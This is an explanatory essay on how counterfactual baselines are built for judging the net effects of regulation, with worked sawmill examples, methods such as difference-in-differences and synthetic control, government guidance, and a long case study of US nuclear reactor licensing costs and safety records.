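# Counterfactual Baselines for Judging the Net Effects of AI Safety Regulation

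## What a counterfactual baseline is and how one is chosen

A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without a particular rule. Economists and government agencies use it to judge how much harm the rule prevented, what costs it added, and whether preventing the harm was worth those costs. They have done this for reactor licensing, building codes and drug approval, and they now do it for laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

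Judging a rule's net effect means comparing what happens with the rule to what would have happened without it. Anyone can observe the first scenario once the rule has been in force for a while, and analysts forecast it when the rule is new. Nobody can observe the second, called the baseline. For example, the same town cannot both have and lack a building code in the same year. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. Because someone has to construct the baseline, two careful people can agree on every accident statistic and still disagree about whether a rule worked.

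### The formula

The EPA (2017), the US environmental regulator, defines a baseline in its guidelines for economists as "the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation". The net effect of a rule is then:

net effect = (harm under the baseline − harm with the rule) − (cost with the rule − cost under the baseline)

The first bracket is the harm prevented. Any harm the rule causes counts as "harm with the rule" and so reduces this figure. The second bracket is the incremental cost, the part of the rule's cost that nobody would have borne under the baseline. It includes delayed products and higher prices as well as compliance spending. Subtracting one from the other requires a common unit, usually money, so the analyst has to put a price on injuries and deaths. US agencies use figures above $10 million for each death avoided.

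This formula uses the baseline twice, once for harm and once for cost, and it has to be the same baseline both times. Analyses frequently use two different baselines because the people who estimate benefits and the people who estimate costs often start from different data.

### Kinds of baseline

Suppose a state orders its sawmills to fit guards on their blades. A frozen baseline assumes that conditions would have stayed as they were just before the rule, so if the mills had 100 accidents in the previous year, they would have had 100 every year. A trend baseline extends the path that accidents followed before the rule, so if they were already falling, it assumes they would have kept falling. A voluntary baseline includes the precautions that mill owners would have taken anyway, from self-interest or fear of lawsuits, or because an insurer offered a discount for guards. An analyst can also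 use a comparison group of similar mills that the rule does not cover, such as those across the state line, as the baseline. Sometimes the realistic alternative to a rule is a different rule, as when the federal government would have ordered cheaper guards two years later if the state had not acted.

These baselines overlap. A trend may be falling because owners were buying guards, in which case an analyst who extends the trend and then subtracts voluntary precautions counts those precautions twice. Mills across the state line also buy guards voluntarily, so a comparison group of those mills already includes voluntary precautions.

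The frozen baseline, which assumes conditions would have stayed as they were, is the easiest to build but the hardest to defend. Even the law of pollution damage does not use it, though the condition before the pollution is often clear. Under the US rules described in *Baseline* (2003), a presentation for officials who assess such damage, the baseline for a polluted marsh is the condition it would be in today without the spill. That may differ from its condition the day before the spill, because other events may have changed the marsh since then.

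### One rule, three answers

Suppose accidents in the sawmills fell from 100 a year before the rule to 60 a year after it. The number of accidents the rule prevented depends on which baseline is compared with that 60. Against a frozen baseline of 100, the rule prevented 40 accidents a year. If the earlier trend would have brought the number down to 70 anyway, the rule prevented 10. If accidents in comparable mills without the rule fell from 100 to 65, the rule prevented 5.

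Suppose each accident does $1 million of harm and, with the rule, the mills spend $12 million a year on guards. Nobody was buying guards the day before the rule. But if accidents had dropped to 70 without a rule, somebody would presumably have paid for the improvement, so suppose the mills would have spent $8 million on guards in that case and $9 million in the case where accidents drop to 65.

| Baseline | Accidents without the rule | Accidents prevented | Spending without the rule | Incremental cost | Net effect per year |
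|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 100 | 40 | $0 | $12 million | +$28 million |
| Trend | 70 | 10 | $8 million | $4 million | +$6 million |
| Comparison group | 65 | 5 | $9 million | $3 million | +$2 million |

The rule produces a net gain in every row, but the size of the gain varies widely, and the last row would show a small loss if each accident did only half a million dollars of harm. Mixing figures from different rows distorts the estimate more. A supporter who takes prevented accidents from the frozen row and incremental cost from the comparison row calculates a gain of $37 million, while an opponent who does the reverse calculates a loss of $7 million. Each figure is defensible on its own, but neither total describes a possible world because it combines two different baselines.

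### Building a baseline from data

The simplest method is before-and-after comparison. The analyst uses the average number of accidents per year before the rule as the baseline, then subtracts the yearly number after it. This assumes that nothing else affecting accidents changed. New machines or a recession that idles half the mills will make that assumption false. The method can also mislead because legislatures tend to act after an unusually bad year. If mills normally have 85 accidents a year and the rule followed a freak year of 100, a return to normal looks as if the rule prevented 15 accidents.

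Fitting a trend line to the earlier years and extending it forward partly addresses this. It assumes the trend would have continued without the regulation, and the result depends heavily on the first year the analyst includes. Five years of data can give a quite different baseline from fifteen.

Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group. The analyst takes the change in the regulated mills (60 − 100 = −40) and subtracts the change in the unregulated ones over the same years (65 − 100 = −35), which leaves −5. This removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as better machines or a recession. The method assumes that without the rule, the regulated mills would have changed as much as the others did, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. The two groups can start at different levels. Economists usually check that the groups moved together before the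 rule, which supports the assumption but cannot settle what would have happened afterward without the rule.

"As much as" can also refer to either an absolute or a proportional drop. If the unregulated mills had started at 50 accidents and fallen to 32.5, the absolute drop would be 17.5, so the baseline for the regulated mills would be 82.5 and the rule would have prevented 22.5 accidents. The proportional drop would be 35 percent, so the baseline would be 65 and the rule would have prevented 5. The data alone give no reason to prefer either baseline.

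Spillovers are the other weak point. A manufacturer that has to build guarded saws for one large state may find it cheaper to sell them everywhere. The rule then reduces accidents in the comparison group too, so the method understates its effect.

Synthetic control is for cases where no single comparison looks right. In the standard example, published in 2010, Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller studied California's 1988 tobacco control law, which raised the cigarette tax and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Smoking in California was already falling faster than in the rest of the country, so the national average made a poor baseline. From 38 states without a comparable program, they found the weighted mix that best matched California before the law on cigarette sales and on factors such as income and cigarette prices. The weights could not be negative and had to add up to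 one. The best mix drew on five states, with Utah and Nevada weighted most heavily, and closely matched Californian sales up to 1988. Sales in this "synthetic California" after 1988 became the baseline. By 2000, annual cigarette sales in the real California were about 26 packs per person below that baseline.

The method assumes that a mix that tracked the regulated case before the rule would have kept tracking it without the rule. A long, close match makes this more believable, but a shock to one of the states in the mix can still make it false. As a check, Abadie and his co-authors ran the same procedure on each of the other 38 states, as if each had passed the law. None showed a gap as large as California's, relative to how well its mix had fit beforehand.

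All of these methods use records from after the rule took effect, and the last two also need a group the rule does not cover. When a rule covers everyone at once, or has not started yet, the analyst has to reason about a world for which there are no data, as historians have done for longer.

### How historians discipline "what if"

The best-known attempt to build a counterfactual baseline is *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), by the economic historian Robert Fogel, who later shared a Nobel prize for this kind of work. Most historians at the time assumed that railroads had been indispensable to American growth. Fogel asked what the economy of 1890 would have lost without them, and built the baseline one part at a time.

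Fogel defined the social saving as the cost of moving the goods of 1890 over the same distances without railroads, minus the cost with them. For farm products shipped between regions, freight rates alone gave a saving of minus $38 million, because boats charged less than trains. Fogel then added costs that the rates left out, including lost or spoiled cargo, transfers between vessels, wagon haulage to the water, and taxpayer spending on canals. The largest addition, $48 million, was for slow boats and frozen waterways, which he priced as the cost of holding bigger stocks of grain and meat through the winter. These additions brought the saving to $73 million, about 0.6 percent of national product. Including farm shipments within regions still left it below 3 percent.

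Fogel also allowed for how people would have adapted to a world without railroads. One version of his baseline included about 5,000 miles of extra canals that engineers could have dug and that somebody would probably have paid for. This is effectively a voluntary baseline, and it made the railroads look even less important.

Nearly all of the sixty years of argument over Fogel's estimates has concerned the baseline, rather than what the railroads actually carried in 1890. Stanley Lebergott (1966) and Peter McClelland (1968) doubted the water rates. Boats in 1890 competed with trains and carried the freight that suited them, so nobody knew what they would have charged if they had needed to carry the whole western harvest. Paul David (1969) objected that cheap transport lets other industries grow larger and more productive, a gain that freight costs do not capture. Fogel defended the estimates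 at length in 1979. In 2016, Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck estimated the effect of removing the railroads county by county, using farmland values and each county's access to markets. They put the annual loss at about 3.2 percent of national product, not far above Fogel's figure, but found that extra canals would have made up little of it. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later added manufacturing and got a much larger loss.

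Fogel had suggested that without railroads, inventors might have developed motor vehicles sooner. In 1978 the philosopher Jon Elster objected on logical grounds that any theory of invention strong enough to imply earlier motor vehicles would very likely imply railroads too, contradicting the assumption that there were none.

The political scientist James Fearon made this kind of consistency central in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991). Scholars who study wars or revolutions have few cases to compare. Fearon pointed out that whenever they say one thing caused another, they are also saying, usually without noticing, that the second would not have happened without the first. He wanted them to state that claim openly and defend it with known facts and general theories. In that defense, the imagined change must be compatible with everything else the argument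 relies on, a condition philosophers call cotenability.

This condition often matters for safety rules because legislatures often pass them after a disaster. A baseline without the rule still has to include the disaster, along with the frightened customers, the lawsuits and the insurers rewriting their policies. Assuming that the mills would have carried on as before removes the disaster as well as the rule.

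In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin collected six tests for a good counterfactual. Among other things, it should name exactly what changes and what follows from the change, be cotenable (its assumptions must be consistent with each other and with the change), and fit established theory and statistical regularities. It should also follow the minimal-rewrite rule, which is to alter as few known historical facts as possible. A bill that passed by two votes could easily have failed, and the world in which it failed is close enough to ours to reason about. A world in which nobody minded sawmill accidents is too distant, because reaching it means rewriting decades of newspapers, court cases and union politics. For a bill that passed almost unanimously, the smallest rewrite is probably a different bill a year later, so the different-rule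 baseline is the natural choice.

Their last test, projectability, is the most useful for regulation because it lets us check a baseline against evidence. Anyone who claims that the mills would have bought guards anyway, for the insurance discount, must also predict that mills elsewhere with the same discount but no rule bought them. The six tests rule out bad baselines, but two or three incompatible ones can easily pass them all.

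### What governments require

In the United States the main text is Circular A-4, the instructions on regulatory analysis that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives to federal agencies. OMB issued it in September 2003 and replaced it with a longer version in November 2023. Executive Order 14192 (White House, 2025) directed OMB to revoke the new version and bring back the 2003 text, which OMB did on February 12, 2025. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, has no later entry on the circular. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, the economist Joseph Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, calls the 2003 text useful but improvable. He criticizes how it handles discount rates, the distribution of costs and benefits, and what counts as a market failure, but does not criticize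 how it handles baselines.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), a research group at George Washington University, compared the 2003 text with the 2023 draft and found the same core guidance on baselines in both. Agencies should forecast the world without the regulation, taking into account how markets will develop, what other rules will change, and how far firms comply with existing rules. Under the 2003 circular, an agency may use a frozen baseline only if it can reasonably forecast that the world without the rule would resemble the present. The circular also states that agencies "must evaluate benefits and costs against the same baseline". The +$37 million and −$7 million above result from breaking this requirement.

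The circular is less strict about presenting more than one baseline. When several baselines are reasonable and the choice would make a large difference, agencies "should consider" measuring against each, and should explain why each is reasonable. The circular's example is a 1998 EPA rule on the disposal of PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals. EPA's economists estimated the costs against the letter of the existing 1979 rule and against the way officials had actually been enforcing it, and the two estimates were very different.

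Choosing a baseline is harder when Congress has ordered the rule. Suppose a statute requires $100 million of spending and the agency, using its own discretion, adds $10 million. The regulation costs $110 million against a pre-statute baseline but only $10 million against a post-statute baseline, because the statute would have required the other $100 million anyway. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) settled this for current practice. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the OMB office that reviews regulations, told agencies to make the pre-statute baseline their primary analysis for any rule that carries out a new statute or court order. They may add a post-statute baseline to isolate the effects of their own discretion.

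Clark also named two situations in which agencies have often used several baselines. The first is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has finished considering public comments. When the agency later makes the rule permanent, OMB encourages separate estimates for the whole rule and for the final version's changes. The second is a program that agencies renew on a schedule, such as general permits for discharging waste into rivers. Comparing the new permit with no permit is legitimate but not very informative, because everyone expected the renewal.

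For the executive order's own accounting, however, only the smaller, incremental number counts in both situations. The order requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs, so the baseline determines how much an agency must offset. For a repeal, the baseline is a world in which the old rule stays. Agencies may count as savings only the costs that firms would have borne after the repeal, because money already spent on compliance can't be recovered by repealing the rule.

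The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual of about 69 "tools", gives Commission staff similar instructions. For a new proposal, officials compare each option with a scenario of no policy change, in which existing European and national laws stay in force while markets and technology keep changing. This rules out a frozen baseline in most cases. Separate tools cover sensitivity analysis, which officials use to address doubts about the scenario, and methods for estimating the causal effects of laws already in force.

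These instructions apply only when someone does the analysis. On April 28, 2026, the European Commission announced changes to the system, which it says it will gradually work into the guidelines and toolbox. *EU* (2026), by Civic Space Watch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, reports complaints that the changes include broad exemptions for urgent proposals. A proposal that skips its impact assessment has no official baseline, so anyone who later judges the law will have to build one.

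American agencies have had to produce baselines for longer, with mixed results. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, graded how adequately the analyses behind 72 federal rules from 2008 to 2010 described the world without the rule, now and in the future. The average grade was 2.4 out of 5. Such grades involve judgment, and Mercatus is generally skeptical of regulation, but the lowest grades leave little room for interpretation. Four of the analyses had no clear baseline, and another fifteen asserted one without any evidence.

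## Nuclear licensing and the rising cost of building reactors

American nuclear plants finished in the 1960s took three to five years to build. By the late 1970s, the same types of reactor routinely took more than twelve. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) puts the inflation-adjusted cost at roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants finished after 1979.

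Safety rules multiplied over the same years, and many people, including the political scientist Roger Pielke, blame them for much of the increase. Testing that claim requires a baseline. Researchers have tried earlier American reactors, reactors abroad and other American construction, and their answers differ widely.

### Two licenses, years apart

For most of the industry's history, a utility needed two approvals from the federal regulator, which was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) until 1975 and has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since. The first was a construction permit. The utility filed a preliminary safety report, the regulator's staff reviewed it, and opponents could object at a public hearing. Once it had the permit, the utility could start building with an incomplete design, and often did. Some years later, with the plant partly built, the utility filed a final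 safety report and applied for the second approval, an operating license. The staff reviewed that report during construction and often asked for amendments, which could mean redesigning parts that were already built.

A utility therefore spent much of the money before it knew the terms on which it could run the plant. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, compiled the records of these reviews and found no rejected applications, though utilities withdrew some. The risk utilities faced was delay and rework.

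### What changed around 1970

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they approve. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued the AEC for taking this duty too lightly, and in July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with them. The ruling required the AEC to write its own environmental impact statement for each plant and to consider effects other than radiation. The AEC did not appeal, and reactor licensing stopped for about 18 months while it rewrote its procedures.

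Benson calculated that construction permit reviews averaged 14 months for permits issued before the ruling, 40 months for applications under review when it came, and 33 months for applications filed afterward. Against a frozen baseline of 14 months, the ruling added 19 months to the review of a new application.

That is almost certainly too much. Benson warns that reviews for permits the AEC issued before the ruling were already getting longer in the late 1960s. The grouping also exaggerates the jump because it separates fast reviews from slow ones. Applications filed in 1970 fall into the 14-month group if they got their permits before July 1971 and into the 40-month group if they were still waiting. Operating license reviews show a similar increase, from 21 months for licenses issued before the ruling to 46 for those under way at the time. But these reviews kept lengthening through the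 1970s, which one round of new environmental paperwork can't explain.

Other requirements were also increasing. The AEC published its first regulatory guides, which tell applicants how the staff interpret the rules, in November 1970. Benson counts 36 new guides on reactor design and construction in 1973, though many may have explained existing rules. In 1972 the commission opened long hearings on emergency core cooling, the systems that keep a reactor from melting when it loses its normal coolant. It then applied the resulting standards to reactors it had already licensed, which was rare for a major requirement. Engineers call such a change to an existing plant a backfit. According to Pielke, builders in the 1970s sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it.

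In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused licensing until February 1980 and then issued hundreds of new requirements, many of which applied to half-built plants.

Some of the delay might have happened under any rules. Benson describes a 1979 study by the economist Linda Cohen, who found that permit hearings in which opponents questioned the plant's ability to prevent or contain accidents ran about 11 months longer than other hearings from the same year. The opponents rarely won, and procedural maneuvers made no measurable difference. Cohen concluded that the regulatory staff were slow mainly because they were unsure whether the reactors were safe. Those doubts would remain in a baseline without the long reviews, and lenders or the utilities' own engineers might have spent part of the same time investigating them. It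 is hard to guess how much, because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited a utility's liability for an accident, which weakened its incentive to check.

### America's own earlier reactors

The obvious baseline is what American reactors cost before the rules changed. Nearly everyone in this debate uses overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if builders finished it in one night and so paid no interest.

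Earlier studies of US costs mostly began with reactors from about 1970, but in 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus went back to the 1950s. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarizes their data, which cover 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all reactors built. The institute favors nuclear power, and Lovering and Nordhaus both worked there. Nordhaus stressed in the institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that US costs had fallen for over a decade before they began to rise in the 1970s.

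Reactor costs were falling in 1970 on a trend baseline that starts in the 1950s, so whatever changed around then has to account for the entire later increase plus the further decline that the trend projects. A baseline that starts in 1970 shows costs rising from the first year, and extending that rise leaves much less of the increase to attribute to later rules.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, argued that the early reactors should not count. The demonstration plants of the 1950s and early 1960s had capacities of tens of megawatts, or a couple of hundred at most. The "turnkey" plants bought between 1964 and 1967, which manufacturers sold finished at a fixed price, had capacities of 600 to 800 megawatts. They argued that little can be learned from either group about building a 1,000-megawatt reactor after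 1970. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused several different things, such as the trend in actual costs and the gap between estimated and final costs.

The critics have the stronger argument on this point. Manufacturers lost heavily on the turnkey plants, so those prices are a poor guide to what construction cost. But starting in 1970 also skews the baseline. The AEC was already tightening its reviews by then, and a trend fitted to the 1970s includes the effects of Calvert Cliffs and the new guides. Extending that trend forward treats the effects of the first rules as if they would have occurred without regulation. Reactors reached their modern size just as the regulation changed, so no good baseline set of large American reactors exists from before the rules.

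The comparison of reactor costs before and after Three Mile Island has more data behind it. Nordhaus reports in the *Breakthrough Journal* that reactors finished under the rules that followed Calvert Cliffs cost about 25 percent more than earlier ones and took over two years longer. Nordhaus also reports that reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it.

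If nothing else would have changed, the accident and the rules that followed it account for that entire second jump. Suppose instead that a reactor costing $100 before the accident would have cost $150 anyway, because of rising wages and longer projects. The accident and the rules then explain $130 of the $180 increase, or 72 percent. If it would have cost $200, they explain 44 percent. It isn't possible to tell from the US data which of these is right. The comparison also has the same sorting problem as Benson's review times, because the plants still unfinished in 1979 included those already in trouble. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 percent of US reactor cancellations came before the accident.

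Utilities would have done some of the rework after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident even without new rules. The accident destroyed a reactor three months into commercial operation and nearly bankrupted its owner, so other utilities had their own reasons to change their plants. They set up an industry inspection body that same year.

Koomey and colleagues' other main complaint is that overnight cost leaves out interest, which can be enormous on a project that takes a decade. They raised it against the claim that nuclear costs need not rise, but it also strengthens the case against the rules, because a regulator who delays a half-built plant adds interest on money already spent. The amount depends on when the delay comes and on interest rates, which were very high around 1980 for reasons unrelated to reactor safety. Pielke calculates that each extra year of review before construction adds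 about $700 million to a $10 billion project, at 7 percent. That calculation charges a full year's interest on $10 billion, most of which the utility has not yet borrowed. The figure would be about right for a finished plant sitting idle while it waited for its operating license.

### Breaking down the increase

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke down the increase in construction costs in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They used detailed accounts for one standard Westinghouse design, in 61 categories, and found that indirect costs made up 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs include engineering, supervision, scheduling and temporary buildings, but not the materials, equipment and labor that go into the plant itself.

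The 72 percent is an accounting category that includes payroll taxes, so it does not measure regulation's share. The engineers who compiled the accounts listed proliferating safety rules first among the causes, followed by the industry's reaction to those rules, rework and low morale, but they did not estimate how much each one contributed.

Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the causes more closely by modeling one structure, the steel and concrete containment building around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled from 1976 to 2017. Until 1987 its dimensions stayed the same, and the cost rose mainly because crews worked more slowly, installing 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour of labor. After 1987 most of the increase came from a new design that has a steel shell five times as thick and can cool itself without pumps or operators.

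They then attributed the increase to broader causes, with about 30 percent coming from safety staff and inspectors directly interfering with the work and about another 30 percent from research and development. The remaining 40 percent or so came from worsening performance on site that no rule had required, such as crews waiting for tools.

The 30 percent figure applies only to the containment building, though people sometimes quote it as the share of nuclear costs due to regulation. The building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of the plant in 1976 and 1987. The split between categories rests on engineering judgment, checked against patents and journal articles, and the researchers acknowledge that safety also influenced the other two categories. The baseline is a 1976 building, five years after Calvert Cliffs, so it already includes whatever the first wave of rules added.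 Thirty percent is a reasonable estimate for direct interference in this one structure after 1976, but the study does not estimate the effect of all safety regulation since the 1960s.

### Reactors abroad

Reactor costs have risen in some countries and fallen in others, which suggests that rising costs are not built into the technology. In France, the state utility built 34 reactors of its 900-megawatt series, typically in 65 to 90 months each. Pielke reports that costs rose only modestly within the series, then went up when the utility moved to larger and more complex designs. In South Korea, costs fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for the first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997, though the latest reactors in the data cost up to $2,061. Costs fell most steeply in China, from about $5,180 per kilowatt for Daya Bay, a plant built from 1987 with French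 technology, to about $1,300 for the newest domestic design. Pielke takes the Chinese figures from *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). All of the dollar figures are overnight costs, which Pielke converted to 2010 dollars.

Some of these numbers are shaky. Koomey and colleagues say the official French study left out €10 billion of engineering, labor and pre-operating costs, which would raise the fleet's overnight cost from €73 billion to €83 billion. The Korean figures come from the company that builds and runs the reactors, and no outsider had audited them.

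If American costs would otherwise have followed Korea's or China's, they would have fallen, so factors specific to the United States account for more than 100 percent of the increase. With France as the baseline, the share is a little below 100 percent. But those factors include wages, lawsuits, contractors and dozens of separate utilities, as well as the NRC. Korea also skipped the expensive stage of inventing reactors by starting with imported ones, so there is little reason to think its costs and America's would otherwise have moved in parallel.

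Lighter safety rules are one possible explanation for China's low costs. Heikkilä (2025), in *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules*, used a cost model to compare two Korean designs. The one adapted for Europe costs clearly more per kilowatt, and much of the difference comes from two features added to meet European rules, a second containment building and a device to catch a melted core. The same thesis compares one French reactor model built in Britain and in China. The British version costs far more, and Heikkilä traces most of that gap to labor and material prices. Cheap labor helps explain why China's costs are low, but not why they fell over decades in which Chinese wages rose many times over.

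China has also built the AP1000, the American model used in Georgia, for much less than it cost there, even though the safety features in the design were essentially the same. Liu and colleagues write in their summary that strengthening regulations and domestic supply chains could make nuclear power more viable, and they do not recommend looser rules.

The stability of the rules fits the evidence better. France and Korea started from American reactor designs and so inherited much of the American approach to safety. But builders there could usually expect to finish under the requirements they had started with, while reactors under construction in the United States in 1979 had to meet requirements introduced after the concrete was poured.

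The effect of repeating a design is hard to separate from the effect of stable rules. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four standard reactor designs that American utilities built most, and that in three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Nordhaus concludes from similar facts that a lack of standardization can't be the main American problem. But two plants with the same reactor could still have different buildings, piping and control rooms, and a rule change halfway through a series makes otherwise identical plants differ. Benson found that plants in the more thoroughly standardized American groups needed fewer amendments to their final safety reports than others of their time, though there were too few of these plants to prove much. Some of the savings credited to repetition in Korea may have come from stable rules.

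Industrial policy is the best-supported explanation for China's lower costs. According to Pielke's account of Liu and colleagues, the share of Chinese-made parts predicts a Chinese plant's cost better than any other factor they examined, because those parts cost about half as much as imported ones. The state also provided cheap loans and steady orders. None of these advantages comes from safety rules, so a fair American baseline would have to exclude the savings from them, unless the NRC kept American suppliers from getting cheaper.

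The foreign comparisons are good evidence that the rise in American reactor costs was avoidable. But they set no lower bound on the share of that rise caused by regulation, and only a very high upper bound.

### Other construction in the United States

Another baseline is the rest of American construction, which also became less productive. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in 2023 that output per construction worker was lower in 2020 than in 1970, while workers in the whole economy had become far more productive. Physical measures such as houses built per worker were also flat or falling, which counts against their initial suspicion that the statistics were bad. In the MIT Climate Portal's *Are nuclear power plants too expensive to build?* (2026), the nuclear engineer Jacopo Buongiorno says the decline has raised the cost of everything from housing to highways and has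 especially hurt complicated projects like reactors.

A reactor built under the rules of 1965 would still have needed welders and concrete crews, so the general decline in construction productivity belongs in the baseline. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the amount of material installed per hour fell about 14 percent in construction generally, and five to six times as fast at nuclear plants. The general decline therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the nuclear one. Nuclear regulation could explain at most the other four fifths, which had causes particular to nuclear construction.

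Regulation probably explains only part of the lost productivity at nuclear construction sites. Productivity fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that the new requirements mattered. But interviews with workers at the time found that they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and crews getting in each other's way. Sudden design changes caused some of these problems, but others would have happened on any badly run site.

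This baseline can also hide some effects of regulation. Highways and dams need environmental reviews under the same law that the court applied in Calvert Cliffs. If such reviews slowed all construction, comparing reactors with highways subtracts that delay and leaves only the effect of rules specific to reactors.

### Rules or management

The argument has become livelier since 2024, as both American parties have come to want more reactors. Nordhaus complains that progressives who support nuclear power now deny that regulation raised its cost, because admitting it would mean admitting that the rules need reform. He criticizes the journalist Rogé Karma, who argued in *The Atlantic* that excessive regulation alone can't have ruined the industry because costs were rising before Three Mile Island. Nordhaus answers that regulation was growing before then too. He is right that a baseline starting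 in 1979 can't measure the effect of the rules of 1971. He also grants that standardization, wages, material prices and the way states regulated utilities contributed.

Pielke identifies changes ordered during construction as the best-documented cause of rising costs. He also lists seven federal policies that raise the cost of nuclear plants relative to gas plants, which are fifteen to twenty times cheaper per kilowatt to build. But a gas plant is a nearly useless baseline, because it has no radioactive core to contain and would be much cheaper to build than a reactor even if neither had any safety rules. Pielke cites a 2010 estimate by NRC staff of the cost of quality assurance, the requirement to document and trace every weld and component. They put it at 15 to 25 percent of construction costs, compared with a system that matched the paperwork to the risk. This comparison is more useful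 because its baseline is a different rule, which is the realistic alternative if Congress ever revises the current one.

People who blame project management can point to how much costs varied under the same rules. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) starts from two cost models of the same kind of reactor entering service in 1987, one representing the best-run American projects and the other the median. The median plant cost $2.53 billion before interest, compared with $1.46 billion for the well-run one, and took 26 months longer.

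In their model the regulator caused 22.2 percent of the gap, less than the design and management team (40.6 percent) or the construction subcontractors (26.1 percent). The researchers call this a stylized exercise, and the regulator's share depends on their choice to attribute to it all the rework that came from starting with an unfinished design. That may overstate the NRC's role, since many utilities chose to start early. But the figure also understates the effect of regulation, because both plants had to meet the rules of 1987, and any requirement that raised the cost of both equally drops out of the comparison. A regulator could have doubled the cost of every reactor in the country and still have caused only 22 percent of the difference between a good project and an ordinary one.

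Both sides' explanations apply to Vogtle, in Georgia, where a group of utilities finished two AP1000 reactors in 2023 and 2024. The utilities used the combined construction and operating license that Congress had created in 1992, rather than the old two-step process. The reactors were still seven years late and cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Buongiorno blames a rush to build before engineers had finished the detailed design. But regulators then had to review each design change, and work stopped while builders waited. A finished design would have meant far fewer stoppages under the same rules, and lighter rules would have made the unfinished design less expensive. These savings overlap, so an analyst who measures each against Vogtle's actual cost and adds them together counts some of the money twice.

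## Whether slower licensing made reactors safer

The delays and rework of the 1970s may have been worth their cost if they prevented accidents. Estimating how many they prevented also requires a baseline, the safety record American reactors would have had if regulators had kept licensing them as quickly as in the mid-1960s. Core melts are too rare for that comparison, so researchers mostly study smaller, more frequent mishaps.

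### What opponents won in licensing hearings

In *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), Cohen sorted the objections that opponents raised in construction permit hearings from the mid-1960s on and recorded the outcome of each. By her subtotals, licensing boards rejected or set aside 87 of 103 objections about safety or the environment. They granted four major ones, all environmental. The most that opponents won on safety was an order for extra monitoring or tests. All 18 objections about accidents failed because they applied to reactors in general and so belonged in rulemaking rather than in a hearing about one plant.

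Yet these were the objections associated with the 11-month delays. Cohen did not think the time was wasted. The boards could have dismissed the objections at the start, and she took their willingness to hear them as a sign that the regulators had doubts too. She also thought the staff prepared its cases more carefully when opponents were present. Arguments in individual hearings also helped produce the general rules on emergency cooling. Cohen warned that proposals to speed up licensing might threaten safety, though in 1979 there was too little operating data to test this.

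If Cohen was right, a long hearing for one plant also made other plants safer, including those that got their licenses quickly. Comparing slowly licensed reactors with quickly licensed ones would then understate the safety benefit, because both groups shared in it.

Other benefits would not show up in a count of mishaps. After a contested review, a New Jersey utility moved a planned plant from Newbold Island to Hope Creek because too many people lived near the first site. The move reduced the harm an accident would cause, but not the chance of one. In New York, Consolidated Edison shut down its Indian Point 1 reactor rather than install expensive emergency cooling, so later statistics did not include a reactor that fell short of the new standard.

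### Slow and fast reviews compared

Benson had the operating data that Cohen lacked. American plants must send the NRC a report after certain problems, such as an unplanned shutdown, a safety system that fails or deteriorates, or a radioactive release above the legal limit. Benson counted these reports from 1984, when uniform reporting criteria replaced the ones in each plant's license, to 2020. This gave him 45,235 monthly counts from 115 reactors, more than half of them zero.

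He used Poisson regression, a method for counts in which each factor multiplies the expected number of events. In simplified form, the model is:

ln(expected reports per month) = year effect + calendar-month effect + β × ln(length of operating license review) + controls

The year effects remove whatever changed for the whole industry in a given year, so the model compares reactors running at the same time. Benson estimated β at about −0.4, so a review 1 percent longer goes with about 0.4 percent fewer reports, and a review twice as long with about 24 percent fewer. His alternative versions of the model gave values from −0.27 to −0.51.

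A more convincing design would compare each reactor with itself over time. Economists do this with reactor fixed effects, which give each reactor a separate constant that absorbs everything about it that never changes, such as its site. Benson could not use them because each reactor had only one operating license review. The length of that review was therefore fixed too, and the constants would have absorbed the effect he wanted to measure.

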